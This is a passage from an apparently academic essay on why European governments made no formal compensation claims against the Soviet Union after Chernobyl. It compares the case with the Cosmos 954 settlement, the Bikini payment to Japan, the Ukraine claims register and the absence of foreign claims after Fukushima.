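Jopling reportedly worried in June 1986 that a British claim would invite Scandinavian claims over acid rain, and he had good reason. Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which falls as acid rain and snow, often in another country. In *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, Wetstone and Rosencranz (1983) named Britain and West Germany as Western Europe's major producers of the gas and described serious effects in Sweden. British officials were unwilling to introduce new controls, but the government's chief scientific adviser, Nicholson (1984), had already written that emissions from power stations and vehicles were believed to contribute to the problem, and that fish were dying in Scandinavian lakes.

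The law made Britain's position more awkward, because the Trail Smelter case also concerned sulphur dioxide fumes. A British lawyer who relied on that case against the Soviet Union would have been making Norway's argument against British power stations. Britain could have replied that Chernobyl was one explosion at one plant, whereas nobody could trace the death of trout in Norway to a particular chimney. That distinction is reasonable, but the Foreign Office may have preferred to avoid having to argue it.

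Governments with reactors also had to consider that they might have an accident themselves. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Disasters (Chernobyl)* (2017), a list of papers in the British Prime Minister's file, includes two pieces of advice sent to her travelling party in Seoul on 3 May 1986. The chief scientific adviser warned against saying that a similar accident could not happen in Britain. Walter Marshall, who ran the state electricity company, thought the refuelling of some British reactors was "comparable in concept". West German plants had at least 305 incidents affecting safety in 1987 alone, according to figures that Segerståhl cites. If states had to pay for all the harm their reactors did abroad, without the caps in the nuclear treaties, any of these governments might have faced an enormous bill after an accident.

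The evidence that such fears influenced a decision is thin. Malone took Jopling's remark from a news agency report, and Jopling did not repeat it when MPs questioned him in July. On 10 July a Conservative MP urged him to keep pressing the Russians to "cough up some cash", and he replied that claims were a matter for the Foreign Office (Hansard, 1986). On 22 July, answering another MP's question about claims against polluting countries in general, Jopling said that the government believed in the "polluter pays" principle but would have to consider individual circumstances (Hansard, 1986). That answer would have suited a government that hoped to collect from one country without paying another, but it is hardly an admission. Britain also reserved its rights despite the worry about acid rain.

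Other countries' behaviour is stronger evidence against fear of precedent as the explanation. West Germany had reactors and produced a great deal of sulphur dioxide, yet Kohl demanded money. Norway had no nuclear power stations and was losing fish in its lakes to other countries' sulphur, so it would have gained from a precedent. Austria had no working nuclear power station either, and its contaminated area was larger than Norway's. Neither Norway nor Austria is known to have claimed. Fear of precedent may well explain why Britain hesitated, but it cannot explain why states across Europe made no claim.

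### Whether Moscow would have paid

There is better evidence that governments expected no money. According to Hansard, a minister, Bonsor, told Parliament in 1996 that it had been unrealistic to expect the Soviet Union to honour a claim. He did not say whether he meant that it was unable to pay or unwilling.

The Soviet Union was short of hard currency, such as dollars and marks, which foreign creditors would accept. It earned most of this from oil and gas, and the oil price fell by more than half between late 1985 and the summer of 1986. It also had to pay for the disaster at home, including resettling 135,000 people. Segerståhl concluded that nobody knew the cost. He found press estimates of four and fourteen billion roubles for the direct cost, one outside estimate of 25 billion dollars, and expert estimates of 50 to 100 billion dollars for the total.

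Soviet exports earned more than 20 billion dollars of hard currency a year. West Germany might have recovered about 100 million dollars for its payments under Section 38, less than half a per cent of that. Moscow could have afforded to pay, but every other government with contaminated pasture would then have asked for the same treatment, so the Soviet Union had its own reasons to fear a precedent.

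The Soviet Union's shortage of money is a better explanation for the absence of claims in its last two years, when it was struggling to pay its ordinary debts. By then West Germany and Britain had gone several years without pressing a claim.

A claim could still have value even if Moscow refused to pay it. On 15 July 1986, five days after Britain gave notice over Chernobyl, the two governments signed an agreement settling financial and property claims from before 1939. Many were for bonds and property that British owners had lost in the Russian Revolution. Almost seventy years after those losses, Britain gave the owners or their heirs some compensation out of Tsarist money held in London since the Revolution. Moscow did not have to find any new money, which presumably made agreement easier.

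Clarke and colleagues observe that states have been reluctant to start slow, expensive pollution lawsuits that they are unlikely to win. That explains the lack of lawsuits better than the lack of a diplomatic note, which takes little time or money to send. But if Moscow had formally rejected a British claim, ministers would have had to retaliate or visibly give up. By reserving their rights, they avoided both. No minister gave this as a reason, but it fits Britain's behaviour well.

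Every claimant had much the same chance of success, so comparing countries cannot test this explanation, though it can test the fear of precedent. Governments could have tried to improve their chances by acting together, since Moscow would have found it harder to dismiss a joint claim from the European Community than one from Kohl. Britain chaired the Community's ministerial meetings in the second half of 1986, and Charles Kennedy, a Scottish MP, asked Jopling what he would do to coordinate claims for farmers. According to Hansard, Jopling had not discussed compensation with the other members and had "no plans to co-ordinate any such claims".

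### Good relations and Soviet openness

No minister is known to have said that the government dropped a claim for the sake of relations with Gorbachev. Most of the evidence concerns what leaders discussed and what they left out.

Margaret Thatcher had said in 1984 that she and Gorbachev could do business together. When she saw the Soviet ambassador on 30 April 1986, she expressed great sympathy and regretted the lack of information, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. In October 1989 a Welsh MP, Dafydd Wigley, asked whether she would raise compensation at her next meeting with Gorbachev. Sir Geoffrey Howe, who had been Foreign Secretary when Britain reserved its rights, answered for her. He said only that she had not raised it when they met in September and that the government's position was the same as in July 1986 (Hansard, 1989).

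Thatcher may have avoided discussing the contamination of Welsh sheep with Gorbachev to spare him embarrassment. It is just as likely that the issue was too low a priority in a year when communist rule was collapsing in Poland and Hungary.

Soviet openness gave governments a more practical reason not to press a claim. A British telegram about the Vienna review meeting of August 1986 praised "serious and well-prepared presentations by the Soviet experts", according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's catalogue. The Soviet Union was still running other reactors of the Chernobyl type, including some near Finland and in Lithuania, across the Baltic from Sweden, and neighbouring countries badly wanted to know what was wrong with them. Soviet engineers would have had good reason to say less if a foreign government was preparing to use their words in a claim.

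The Soviet experts were less open than they seemed. In Vienna they mostly blamed the operators, although the Politburo had heard on 3 July that the design was also at fault. According to Savranskaya's summary, Boris Shcherbina, the head of the investigating commission, told the Politburo that day that there had been 1,042 emergency shutdowns at Soviet power plants in the latest five-year plan, including 381 at stations with Chernobyl-type reactors. He wanted the country to stop building reactors of this type. If governments did hold back claims to keep receiving information, the information they received was incomplete.

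Finland risked losing more than information if it pressed a claim. It ran two Soviet-designed reactors at Loviisa, on its south coast, and Segerståhl notes that it returned their used fuel to the Soviet Union. A wish to keep good relations may therefore explain why Finland made no claim, although no Finnish minister is known to have given this reason.

The timing makes it unlikely that West Germany held back to protect its relations with Moscow. In October 1986 Kohl compared Gorbachev's skill at public relations with that of Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, and relations between the two governments became very cold. A formal claim that autumn could hardly have done much more damage, but Bonn turned to new liability rules instead.

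The explanation is more convincing for 1990, when Kohl needed Soviet consent to German unification. Germany promised 12 billion marks towards the withdrawal of Soviet troops from the east of the country, more than twenty-five times what West Germany had paid its own people in compensation for Chernobyl. Kohl's government was unlikely to ask for farm losses from the accident to be deducted from that sum.

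### Rules instead of money

The West German and British governments both told their parliaments that they were working on better rules. It is less clear that they gave up compensation to get them, since none of the treaties that followed required a state to drop a claim over Chernobyl.

| Treaty | What it offered a neighbouring state | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Early notification convention, 1986 | A binding duty to report accidents that could affect other countries | 1986 |
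| Assistance convention, 1986 | A duty to cooperate in arranging help after an accident | 1987 |
| Joint Protocol, 1988 | A link between the Paris and Vienna liability treaties | 1992 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | International benchmarks for civil nuclear power plants on land | 1996 |
| Protocol amending the Vienna Convention, 1997 | Higher minimum liability and a wider definition of damage | 2003 |
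| Convention on Supplementary Compensation, 1997 | Extra compensation from a pool of public money | 2015 |

The two conventions of 1986 dealt with governments' loudest complaint, that nobody had told them about the accident. Negotiators finished both within about four months, a speed the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls unprecedented. The Soviet Union had little reason to object. Gorbachev had called for an international system for the safe development of nuclear energy, and promising to warn other countries of future accidents was a much smaller burden than compensating them for Chernobyl.

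The 1994 convention was a larger concession, because governments had previously treated reactor safety as their own business. Its members report on their plants and question one another's reports, but a country that falls short faces no penalty. The convention does not cover research reactors.

The Joint Protocol closed the gap between the two liability treaties. Once both countries had joined, a Bavarian farmer whose milk was contaminated by an accident in Hungary could claim from the Hungarian operator, even though Hungary belonged to the Vienna treaty and Germany to the Paris treaty. Hungary joined the protocol in 1990, but Germany, which had called firmly for a worldwide liability system in 1986, did not ratify it until 2001. In 2006, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency still listed Britain as having signed but not ratified it.

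In 1997 states raised the minimum liability under the Vienna Convention to about 400 million dollars, roughly eight times the old figure at 1986 gold prices. They also broadened the definition of damage to cover more of the losses Chernobyl had caused, such as the cost of preventive measures and harm to the environment. According to Šoljan, insurers objected that people might take "any manner of action (including going to holiday)" and then claim it was a reasonable precaution. *Nuclear Compensation* (Miyazaki, 2021) suggests that the limits in the international conventions may still be too low, and argues that capping what a plant's owner must pay encourages the owner to take risks at other people's expense.

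By March 2006 only Argentina, Belarus, Latvia, Morocco and Romania had ratified the 1997 protocol. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's tables, these five had three of the world's 443 working power reactors between them. If governments had given up their claims in exchange for better liability rules, they would probably have adopted the rules sooner.

### Why state liability was left out

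None of these treaties made a state liable to other states for damage from an accident, so they left the main question of 1986 unanswered. Governments did consider such a rule. In February 1987 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency asked the agency's staff whether states needed a new agreement on state liability. The staff suggested a working group of government experts.

In 1988 Austria, Egypt, East Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland sponsored a draft resolution asking the board to continue its work on "international liability". Some delegates objected because they feared that debating state liability would distract governments from strengthening the liability of operators. According to Šoljan, the final version therefore referred only to "the question of liability for damage arising from a nuclear accident". The agency put state liability back on the agenda in 1990,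 when it asked a new committee to study it alongside civil liability. Seven years of negotiation in the committee led to the two agreements of 1997, which rely on operators and a shared fund for compensation.

The delegates' explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A weak treaty on operators' liability was more useful to victims than an abandoned draft on states' liability. Clarke and colleagues quote a less flattering explanation from the legal scholar Gaines, who blamed governments' unwillingness to give up sovereignty over their own resources in return for a clear rule. The states with the most reactors were also the most likely to owe money under such a rule. This probably influenced their votes, although that is an inference.

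Three of the sponsors of the general resolution in Vienna were Soviet allies. Supporting it was much safer for the Polish government than claiming compensation from Moscow.

Austria again does not fit well with the idea that better compensation rules were the reason for not claiming. It wanted state liability and did not get it, and it belonged to neither of the main liability treaties. It gained some protection from the rules on notification and safety, but much less from the rules on compensation than Germany or Sweden did. If that idea were right, Austria had the least reason not to claim. Sweden does not fit well either, because its officials had largely given up on suing four months before states adopted the first of the new treaties.

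### The money that went east

Western governments eventually sent Ukraine large sums of money for Chernobyl. Soviet workers had hurriedly enclosed the ruined reactor in a steel and concrete shelter by November 1986. Within ten years, engineers were worried that the shelter might collapse and release radioactive dust. The other reactors at the station were still producing electricity.

In December 1995 Ukraine agreed to close the station by 2000, and the G7 group of large industrial democracies and the European Commission agreed to help pay for the consequences. Two years later the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), whose shareholders are mostly governments, opened a fund for the shelter. The whole project cost about 2.1 billion euros. About 1.5 billion of this went on a steel arch, which engineers slid over the old shelter in November 2016.

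More than forty governments contributed to the project. The largest sums came from the EBRD's own resources, the European Commission and the United States. Germany, Britain, Sweden, Norway and Austria, which had never claimed compensation for the fallout, also gave money to help contain what was left of the reactor. Russia gave a smaller amount. Ignoring inflation, the project cost about nine times as much as all of West Germany's compensation payments after the accident.

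Paying for the arch over the destroyed reactor was a sensible use of public money because it reduced the risk of another release. Compensation would have repaid governments for milk that farmers had poured away years before. Because donors were offering money, they could also insist that Ukraine shut down Chernobyl's last working reactor, which it did in December 2000. They would have had a much weaker position if they had begun by demanding compensation.

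The international fund for the shelter over the destroyed reactor helps to explain why governments did not return to the question of compensation in the 1990s. Nobody was planning such a fund in 1986, so it cannot explain why they were silent then.

### Russia, Ukraine and the old claim

After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, a claimant would also have had to decide which state to claim from. Russia took over the Soviet seat at the United Nations and committed to carrying out Soviet treaty obligations, but the power station was in Ukraine, which now owned it.

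The successor states divided responsibility for ordinary Soviet debts in a treaty of December 1991, which set Russia's share at about 61 per cent and Ukraine's at about 16 per cent. Russia later offered to pay everything in exchange for all Soviet property abroad, and in practice it took over the debts, although Ukraine's parliament never ratified the exchange. These arrangements covered money the Soviet Union had borrowed. No creditor could identify a sum owed for Chernobyl, because no government had claimed one and no tribunal had awarded one.

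Russia would have been a more natural target than Ukraine. Lawyers generally hold that a state that continues an old one remains responsible for the old state's wrongful acts, and that a new state that separated from it does not automatically share that responsibility. Moscow had also controlled the ministries that designed, approved and supervised the reactor. But Russia might have replied that the plant and its operator now belonged to Ukraine, and the two governments could have spent years blaming each other.

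Ukraine would have been an easier defendant in a claim against the plant's operator, but suing it would have been terrible politically. Ukraine was poor, was among the countries with the worst contamination, and was paying for the care of its own victims. A Western government would have been asking Ukraine to pay for fallout while raising money to make its reactor safe.

Western governments also had political reasons not to seek compensation from Russia. In the 1990s they were lending it money and wanted its help in securing nuclear material and improving the remaining Soviet-built reactors. A claim over Chernobyl would have been especially badly timed in early 1996, just before the nuclear safety summit in Moscow.

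Waiting was also legally risky, because under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles a state can lose a claim if its conduct shows it has accepted that the claim has lapsed. Britain's 1986 notice would have given it some protection, but after years of silence even Britain would have had trouble explaining the delay. In August 2017 Russia announced that it had paid off the last of the Soviet Union's foreign debt, 125 million dollars owed to Bosnia and Herzegovina.

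## Cases in which a state was paid

On 2 April 1981, five years before Chernobyl, the Soviet Union agreed to pay Canada three million Canadian dollars over the crash of Cosmos 954, a satellite with a nuclear reactor on board that had dropped radioactive material on Canadian territory. The Soviet government had been slow to explain that accident, as it later was with Chernobyl. The payment shows that it did not refuse such claims on principle, so the absence of claims after Chernobyl must have another explanation.

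### A reactor falls on Canada

The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, launched in September 1977, re-entered the atmosphere off Canada's west coast on 24 January 1978 and broke up, scattering debris over parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet Union had given no warning, according to Canada's statement of claim, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Later that day the Soviet ambassador in Ottawa told officials that there should be no sizeable hazard because the reactor was designed to be destroyed on re-entry, but Canadian searchers later found fragments radioactive enough to kill.

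Canada sent Moscow a list of urgent questions and received the most useful answers four months later, at the end of May. Canada's armed forces and nuclear regulator searched a huge area of the north until October, with American help. Canada had declined a Soviet offer to send specialists. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) suggests that Moscow may have suspected the Canadians of searching partly to learn how the satellite was built, but finds no sign that intelligence work accounted for much of the sum Canada claimed.

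Nobody disputed where the debris came from. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering on it, and Soviet representatives acknowledged its origin at a United Nations committee and in a diplomatic note.

### What the 1972 convention supplied

Canada and the Soviet Union had both joined the 1972 convention on liability for damage caused by space objects. It makes a state that launches an object "absolutely liable" for damage the object does on the ground, regardless of fault and without a cap. The state itself was liable, so Moscow could not have sent Canada to a separate enterprise with no money, as the Bonn court later sent a plaintiff to the Chernobyl power station.

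The convention also requires a government to present its claim through diplomatic channels within a year of the damage, or of learning which state is liable, though it may revise the claim later if the full extent of the damage was not yet known. Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, a day before the anniversary of the crash. (The main text of Schwartz and Berlin's article gives 23 March, but a footnote gives the January date.) Britain had no such deadline after Chernobyl.

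If the two states have not settled within a year of the claimant submitting its documents, either can demand a claims commission of three members. A state cannot block the commission by refusing to appoint its member, because the chair can then decide the case alone. The commission's decision is binding only if both states have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith, though ignoring it would still have been embarrassing.

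Soviet and Canadian negotiators first met in February 1980, about when Canada would have become entitled to ask for a commission. This timing is what one would expect if the Soviet government preferred a private settlement to a published decision, though it may be a coincidence.

The Soviet Union had accepted unlimited strict liability by treaty for damage from a reactor in orbit, but not from one on the ground.

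The convention left open whether Canada had suffered any damage. The debris had not killed anyone or destroyed a building, and the convention covers only harm to people and loss of or damage to property. Canada argued that radioactive debris damages land by making it unfit for use. Schwartz and Berlin defend this argument with a hypothetical case in which an army on exercise strays over the border, lays a few mines and forgets where they are. The neighbouring country has to search the whole area before anyone can use it again, so they argue that it should recover the full cost of the search, even if it finds only a few mines. A West German official could have used the same reasoning to explain why farmers kept cows off pasture before anyone had measured the grass.

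### What Canada claimed and what it left out

Canada spent nearly 14 million dollars on the search and clean-up and claimed a little over 6 million. Its statement of claim divides the work into two phases.

| Phase (1978) | Total cost (Canadian dollars) | Amount claimed (Canadian dollars) | Share claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 | 37% |
| 21 April to 15 October | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 | 85% |
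| Total | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 | 43% |

Canada left out of its claim any costs it would have had to pay anyway. For an air force crew searching the tundra for debris, it could claim overtime but not ordinary salaries. *Canada claims $4M for satellite hunt* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, mentions overtime, extra travel and rented equipment as the kind of cost Canada was thought to be claiming. According to *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), a note in a Canadian law yearbook, the government excluded ordinary costs because it read the convention strictly. This was a sensible choice, as four decades later the International Court of Justice refused to make Nicaragua pay the regular salaries of Costa Rican officials.

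The claim also excluded interest and the cost of the American help, which Schwartz and Berlin put at about three million dollars. Canada claimed an exact sum but reserved the right to claim for damage that came to light later. In 1986, Britain reserved its rights instead of making a claim.

In addition to its claim under the convention, Canada argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty merely by entering its airspace, and that strict liability had become a general principle of international law for high-risk activities, particularly those using nuclear energy. If such a principle existed, the Soviet Union would have been strictly liable for Chernobyl as well. Schwartz and Berlin thought that the claim for mere trespass was extremely weak and that the Soviet side could have insisted on settling the case under the convention alone.

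The settlement left all of this undecided. In the protocol that the two governments signed in Moscow, published by the Government of Canada (1981), the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars "in full and final settlement of all matters" connected with the satellite, and Canada agreed to accept the payment. The protocol's three short articles do not mention liability or the 1972 convention. The Los Angeles Times mistakenly dated the payment to 1980, the year of the negotiations.

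Canada received half of its claim and about a fifth of what it had spent. The yearbook note warns against concluding that the convention provides poor compensation, because the negotiators also had to consider earlier lump-sum settlements, the length of the talks and politics. Pietkiewicz concludes in *The “Liability Convention” in a Clash with Practice* that the case shows the convention to be a reliable basis for settling such disputes. One settlement for half the claim is limited evidence for that, although the procedure did work in poor political conditions. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan two months before the first session, and Canada boycotted the Moscow Olympics between the second and the third.

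The Soviet payment to Canada weakens two of the explanations for the silence after Chernobyl. It shows that a state could claim compensation without friendly relations with Moscow, and that Moscow could be brought to pay a foreign government for radioactive contamination. When Sir Nicholas Bonsor told Parliament that it had been unrealistic to expect the Soviet Union to honour such claims, he did not mention this payment. He could have argued that three million Canadian dollars was a trivial sum and that a treaty had obliged Moscow to pay it. In 1986 the claims would have been much larger, and no treaty would have required Moscow to pay them.

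### The American payment to Japan

The United States paid Japan in 1955 without any treaty on the subject. On 1 March 1954 it had tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout fell on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat outside the area the Americans had declared dangerous. All 23 men on board developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

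Other boats also brought contaminated tuna home from the Pacific, and Japanese inspectors condemned hundreds of tons of it. Shoppers stopped buying tuna, much as German shoppers later stopped buying radishes, so fishermen with clean catches also lost money.

American officials were not clearly more willing to accept blame than Soviet officials were in 1986. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, publicly suggested that the boat must have been inside the danger area. But the US government badly wanted to end the dispute. Japan had regained its independence only in 1952 and was an important ally with American bases there. Millions of Japanese were signing petitions against hydrogen bombs, and the US government wanted to keep testing them in the Pacific.

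In an exchange of notes on 4 January 1955, the United States gave Japan two million dollars. The payment was ex gratia, "without reference to the question of legal liability", and Japan accepted it as full settlement of all claims over the 1954 nuclear tests. The sum was smaller than Japanese officials' estimates of the loss. The Japanese government divided it between the crew and the fishing industry, so no one had to prove in an American court how much the tests had lowered the price of tuna.

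The Soviet government could have made an offer of this kind in 1986. An ex gratia payment sets a much weaker legal precedent than an admission of liability. But the United States was dealing with a single government, which could promise that the matter was closed. A Soviet payment to West Germany would not have secured such a promise from Sweden, Austria or Britain, which would all have learned of the payment from the press.

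The Bikini payment did little to develop the law, because the United States had taken care to prevent that. Seven years after the test, the UN General Assembly declared that states bear responsibility for actions that might harm other peoples by increasing radioactive fallout. *Nuclear Weapons and the Ecology* (Nanda and Lowe, 1990) gives the vote as 74 to none, with 17 abstentions. A claimant after Chernobyl could have quoted the resolution, but it did not oblige anyone to pay a particular sum.

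### A claims system for Ukraine, with no money in it yet

Governments have recently set up for Ukraine most of what potential claimants lacked in 1986. The Register of Damage for Ukraine, created in 2023 under the Council of Europe, collects claims and evidence of losses from Russia's invasion. It began taking claims in April 2024 and opened the last of its 43 categories, including environmental damage, in September 2026. By then it had received 195,000 claims and recorded about 65,000 as eligible, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (2026).

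A claims commission, not the register, will decide what each claimant should receive. States agreed to create it at a conference in The Hague in December 2025. The Register of Damage for Ukraine's *Diplomatic conference hosted by Council of Europe and the Netherlands adopts convention* reports that thirty-four states and the European Union signed the convention as soon as it opened. Under its terms, published in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2026), a panel of three experts will examine each claim and recommend an amount. The convention requires the commission to treat Russia as responsible for all the damage its wrongful acts have caused, so the panels do not have to decide whether Russia broke international law by invading, but claimants still have to substantiate their losses.

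Russia has not agreed to any of this. Under the convention, the members "expect" Russia to fund the awards, and none of them has to. Claimants cannot enforce an award in a member's national courts unless that country's law expressly allows it. Russia may join at any time, but only if it accepts responsibility and promises to pay. A compensation fund is planned but does not yet exist. Western governments froze roughly 300 billion dollars of Russian central bank reserves in 2022, but the convention does not assign that money to claimants.

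The commission does not exist yet either. The convention needs 25 ratifications from members that together account for at least half of the register's 2025 budget. By 1 October 2026, only nine states and the European Union had ratified it, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026). Mykola Tochytskyi, Ukraine's representative at the Council of Europe, warned that trust in the system would not grow until people saw a first payment.

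The UN Security Council has made an unwilling state pay compensation on this scale. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council took a share of Iraq's oil revenue, and a UN commission paid out more than 52 billion dollars from it over three decades. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed such a measure in 1986, as Russia could today.

### The drone strike on the Chernobyl shelter

On 14 February 2025 a drone carrying explosives tore a hole in the steel arch over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied it. The damage appears to fall within the new system because it happened on Ukrainian territory after 24 February 2022, the earliest date the convention covers. The plant also belongs to the Ukrainian state, and the convention covers losses of the state and its enterprises.

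Ukraine has been able to register such losses since 29 April 2026, when the register opened categories for damaged infrastructure (President of Ukraine, *The International Register of Damage Caused by Russia’s Aggression Against Ukraine*, 2026). The Register of Damage for Ukraine's *Damage or destruction of critical and non critical infrastructure* lists military attacks among its examples. Ukraine would have to show that the drone was Russian, because the commission's starting point about responsibility covers only what Russia did. Ukraine would probably not have to prove that hitting a nuclear site broke a separate rule, because the convention covers damage from the invasion as a whole.

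A neighbouring country would have much more trouble claiming compensation. If the strike had sent radioactive dust over Polish farms, the damage would have fallen outside the convention, which on the most natural reading covers only damage within Ukraine, in its waters, or to its ships and aircraft. Poland would have had to claim from Russia under customary law, much as Sweden could have claimed from the Soviet Union in 1986.

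### The cases beside Chernobyl

The table's figure for Ukraine's losses comes from a joint assessment by the World Bank, the Ukrainian government, the European Commission and the United Nations, as reported in Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine opens international register of damage for Russian aggression* (2026).

| | Cosmos 954 | Bikini test | War in Ukraine | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on compensation | Yes, in force before the crash | None | Signed during the war, not in force | None that bound the Soviet Union |
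| Size of loss | About 14 million Canadian dollars | Several million US dollars | 195.1 billion US dollars in direct damage by the end of 2025 | More than 200 million US dollars in West German payments alone |
| States with a possible claim | One | One main claimant, Japan | One, plus many private claimants | A dozen or more |
| Relations with the state asked to pay | Poor | Close allies | At war | Mixed: some Soviet allies, some neutrals, some NATO members |
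| Result | 3 million Canadian dollars, liability not mentioned | 2 million US dollars, ex gratia | No payment yet | No known formal claim |

Cosmos 954 is the best comparison because the Soviet Union was the state that could be asked to pay both times. But the convention on space objects did not cover power stations, and the number of governments that might seek compensation rose from one in 1981 to a dozen or more in 1986. Either difference could explain why the outcomes differed, and this case alone is not enough to separate their effects.

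The United States paid Japan after the 1954 nuclear test at Bikini without a treaty requiring it to, so a treaty is not essential when there is one main claimant and the bill is small. The comparison with Chernobyl is of limited use, because Chernobyl had many potential claimants and a much larger potential bill, and because the United States needed Japan's goodwill far more than the Soviet Union needed West Germany's in May 1986. Canada's payment to the United States in the Trail Smelter case also involved one claimant, a modest bill and a friendly neighbour, although Canada had agreed to arbitration by treaty.

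These cases are also on the list because they ended in payment, so they make claiming look more normal than it is. Schwartz and Berlin cite a newspaper's count of at least 45 occasions before 1979 when pieces of one country's rockets, missiles or satellites were found in another, including one that reportedly killed a cow in Cuba. Yet Canada's claim was the first by one state against another for damage from a falling space object. Before the American space station Skylab scattered debris over Australia in July 1979, NASA's general counsel had promised that the United States would pay for any damage. Nobody reported any, and Australia did not claim. Most of these objects did little or no harm, so their owners had little to pay for.

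The Ukrainian case suggests that governments will support a claim even for a large loss if they already regard the other state as an enemy. They have accepted the cost of a register and a treaty without knowing whether Russia will ever pay. In 1986, by contrast, West Germany did not submit a claim, although it had most of its claim forms ready and the Soviet Union had recently paid Canada.

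## Fukushima and the absence of claims against Japan

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the coast of Japan sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, about 230 kilometres north-east of Tokyo. The flood cut power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Only this accident and Chernobyl have reached level seven, the top of the international scale for nuclear accidents.

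Japan was in many ways easier to claim compensation from than the Soviet Union. It could afford to pay, it published its radiation measurements, and it had agreed in advance that certain other states could take it to the International Court of Justice. Several governments quarrelled with Japan over the Fukushima plant in the fifteen years after the accident, but none appears to have claimed compensation for damage.

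### Where the radioactivity went

The plant began releasing radioactive material into the air on 12 March. The rate rose and fell sharply over the next week, but by the start of April it was thousands of times lower, according to UNSCEAR, the United Nations scientific committee on radiation.

Most of the radioactive material from Fukushima blew out to sea. *Long-range transport of radiocaesium derived from global fallout and the Fukushima accident* (Aoyama 2018) estimates that 15 to 20 petabecquerels of caesium-137 escaped into the air (a petabecquerel is a thousand trillion becquerels) and that about 80 per cent of it fell on the ocean. Contaminated water leaking from the plant carried another 3.5 petabecquerels into the Pacific. *Time evolution of Fukushima-derived radiocesium in the western subtropical gyre* puts the amount that fell on land at 2.4 petabecquerels. Chernobyl released about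 85 petabecquerels, mostly over land.

Even in Japan, the heavy contamination was fairly local. The city of Tsukuba, about 170 kilometres from the plant, received 25,500 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre in 2011, below the 37,000 at which the IAEA counted ground in Europe as contaminated. Aoyama's records also show that Chernobyl left 135 becquerels per square metre in Tsukuba in 1986. Japan too could therefore in theory have complained to Moscow, although weapons tests had already left more than thirty times as much there.

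Traces of radioactive gas reached California within a week of the first release. But people outside Japan received less than 0.01 millisieverts on average in the first year, no more than a person gets from natural sources in a day or two. By 2012, caesium levels in the sea just off the plant were only slightly higher than before the accident, according to the UN information service UNIS Vienna.

After Fukushima, no foreign government is known to have told its own farmers to destroy crops, as West Germany did after Chernobyl in 1986. The losses abroad were mostly indirect. In summer 2013, for example, the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), admitted that contaminated water was leaking into the sea. South Korean shoppers then bought less fish, including fish that Korean boats had caught in clean water.

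The United States had some direct costs. About 70,000 people connected with its Defense Department were in Japan at the time, and the department calculated their radiation doses. UNSCEAR used the department's readings, which gave hourly concentrations of several radioactive substances in the air at five places over two months. Canada had billed the Soviet Union for very similar work after the crash of Cosmos 954, probably with no better records. The United States is not known to have billed Japan. It was helping an ally after a disaster that had killed nearly 20,000 people, and a bill for the monitoring would have looked petty.

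The lack of damage abroad may be enough to explain why nobody claimed compensation from Japan. South Korean farmers in 2011 had no evidence of loss comparable to the carcasses that Swedish reindeer herders could show in 1986.

### What Japan paid at home

Japanese victims could rely on a strong law. A 1961 statute makes the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable, with no upper limit, unless a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character causes the damage. TEPCO might have argued that the tsunami was such a disaster, but the government considered that the exception did not apply.

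Pelzer reports in *Nuclear Accidents* that by 5 February 2016 the victims had received 5.9 trillion yen, or about 46 billion euros. Individuals had made 872,000 claims, people who had left their homes without an evacuation order had made another 1.3 million, and companies and sole traders had made 390,000. The payments equalled about 1.1 per cent of Japan's annual national output, whereas the West German payments after Chernobyl came to about 0.025 per cent. In December 2023 the Japanese government raised its estimate of the eventual total to 9.2 trillion yen.

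TEPCO could not have raised this money alone. A state-backed fund supplied most of it, and the government took control of the company in 2012.

Japanese judges disagreed for years about whether the state was itself at fault. Much of the argument was about a 2002 expert report that acknowledged a large tsunami could hit Fukushima. Two high courts held that the state should have acted on it. By then, lower courts had split evenly in fourteen rulings on the state's liability, according to the International Bar Association's *Courts order Japanese government to pay damages for historic nuclear disaster*.

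Japan's Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable in four suits by evacuees (Lee, *Japanese Court Rules "No State Responsibility for Fukushima Nuclear Accident"*). The majority reasoned that the actual tsunami was much larger than the one the experts had described, so a sea wall designed for the smaller wave would probably not have kept the water out.

### The law available to a foreign claimant

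Like the Soviet Union in 1986, Japan in 2011 belonged to none of the treaties on nuclear liability. This mattered less in Japan's case because foreign victims could sue TEPCO in a Japanese court under the 1961 statute, and a solvent government backed the company. The statute was more generous than the treaties because it did not cap liability.

Japan joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation in January 2015, which brought the treaty into force that April. The convention does not cover the 2011 accident. It also generally requires victims to sue in the country where the accident happened, and foreign victims could already sue in Japanese courts. South Korea, China and Russia, the neighbours most likely to complain, had not joined.

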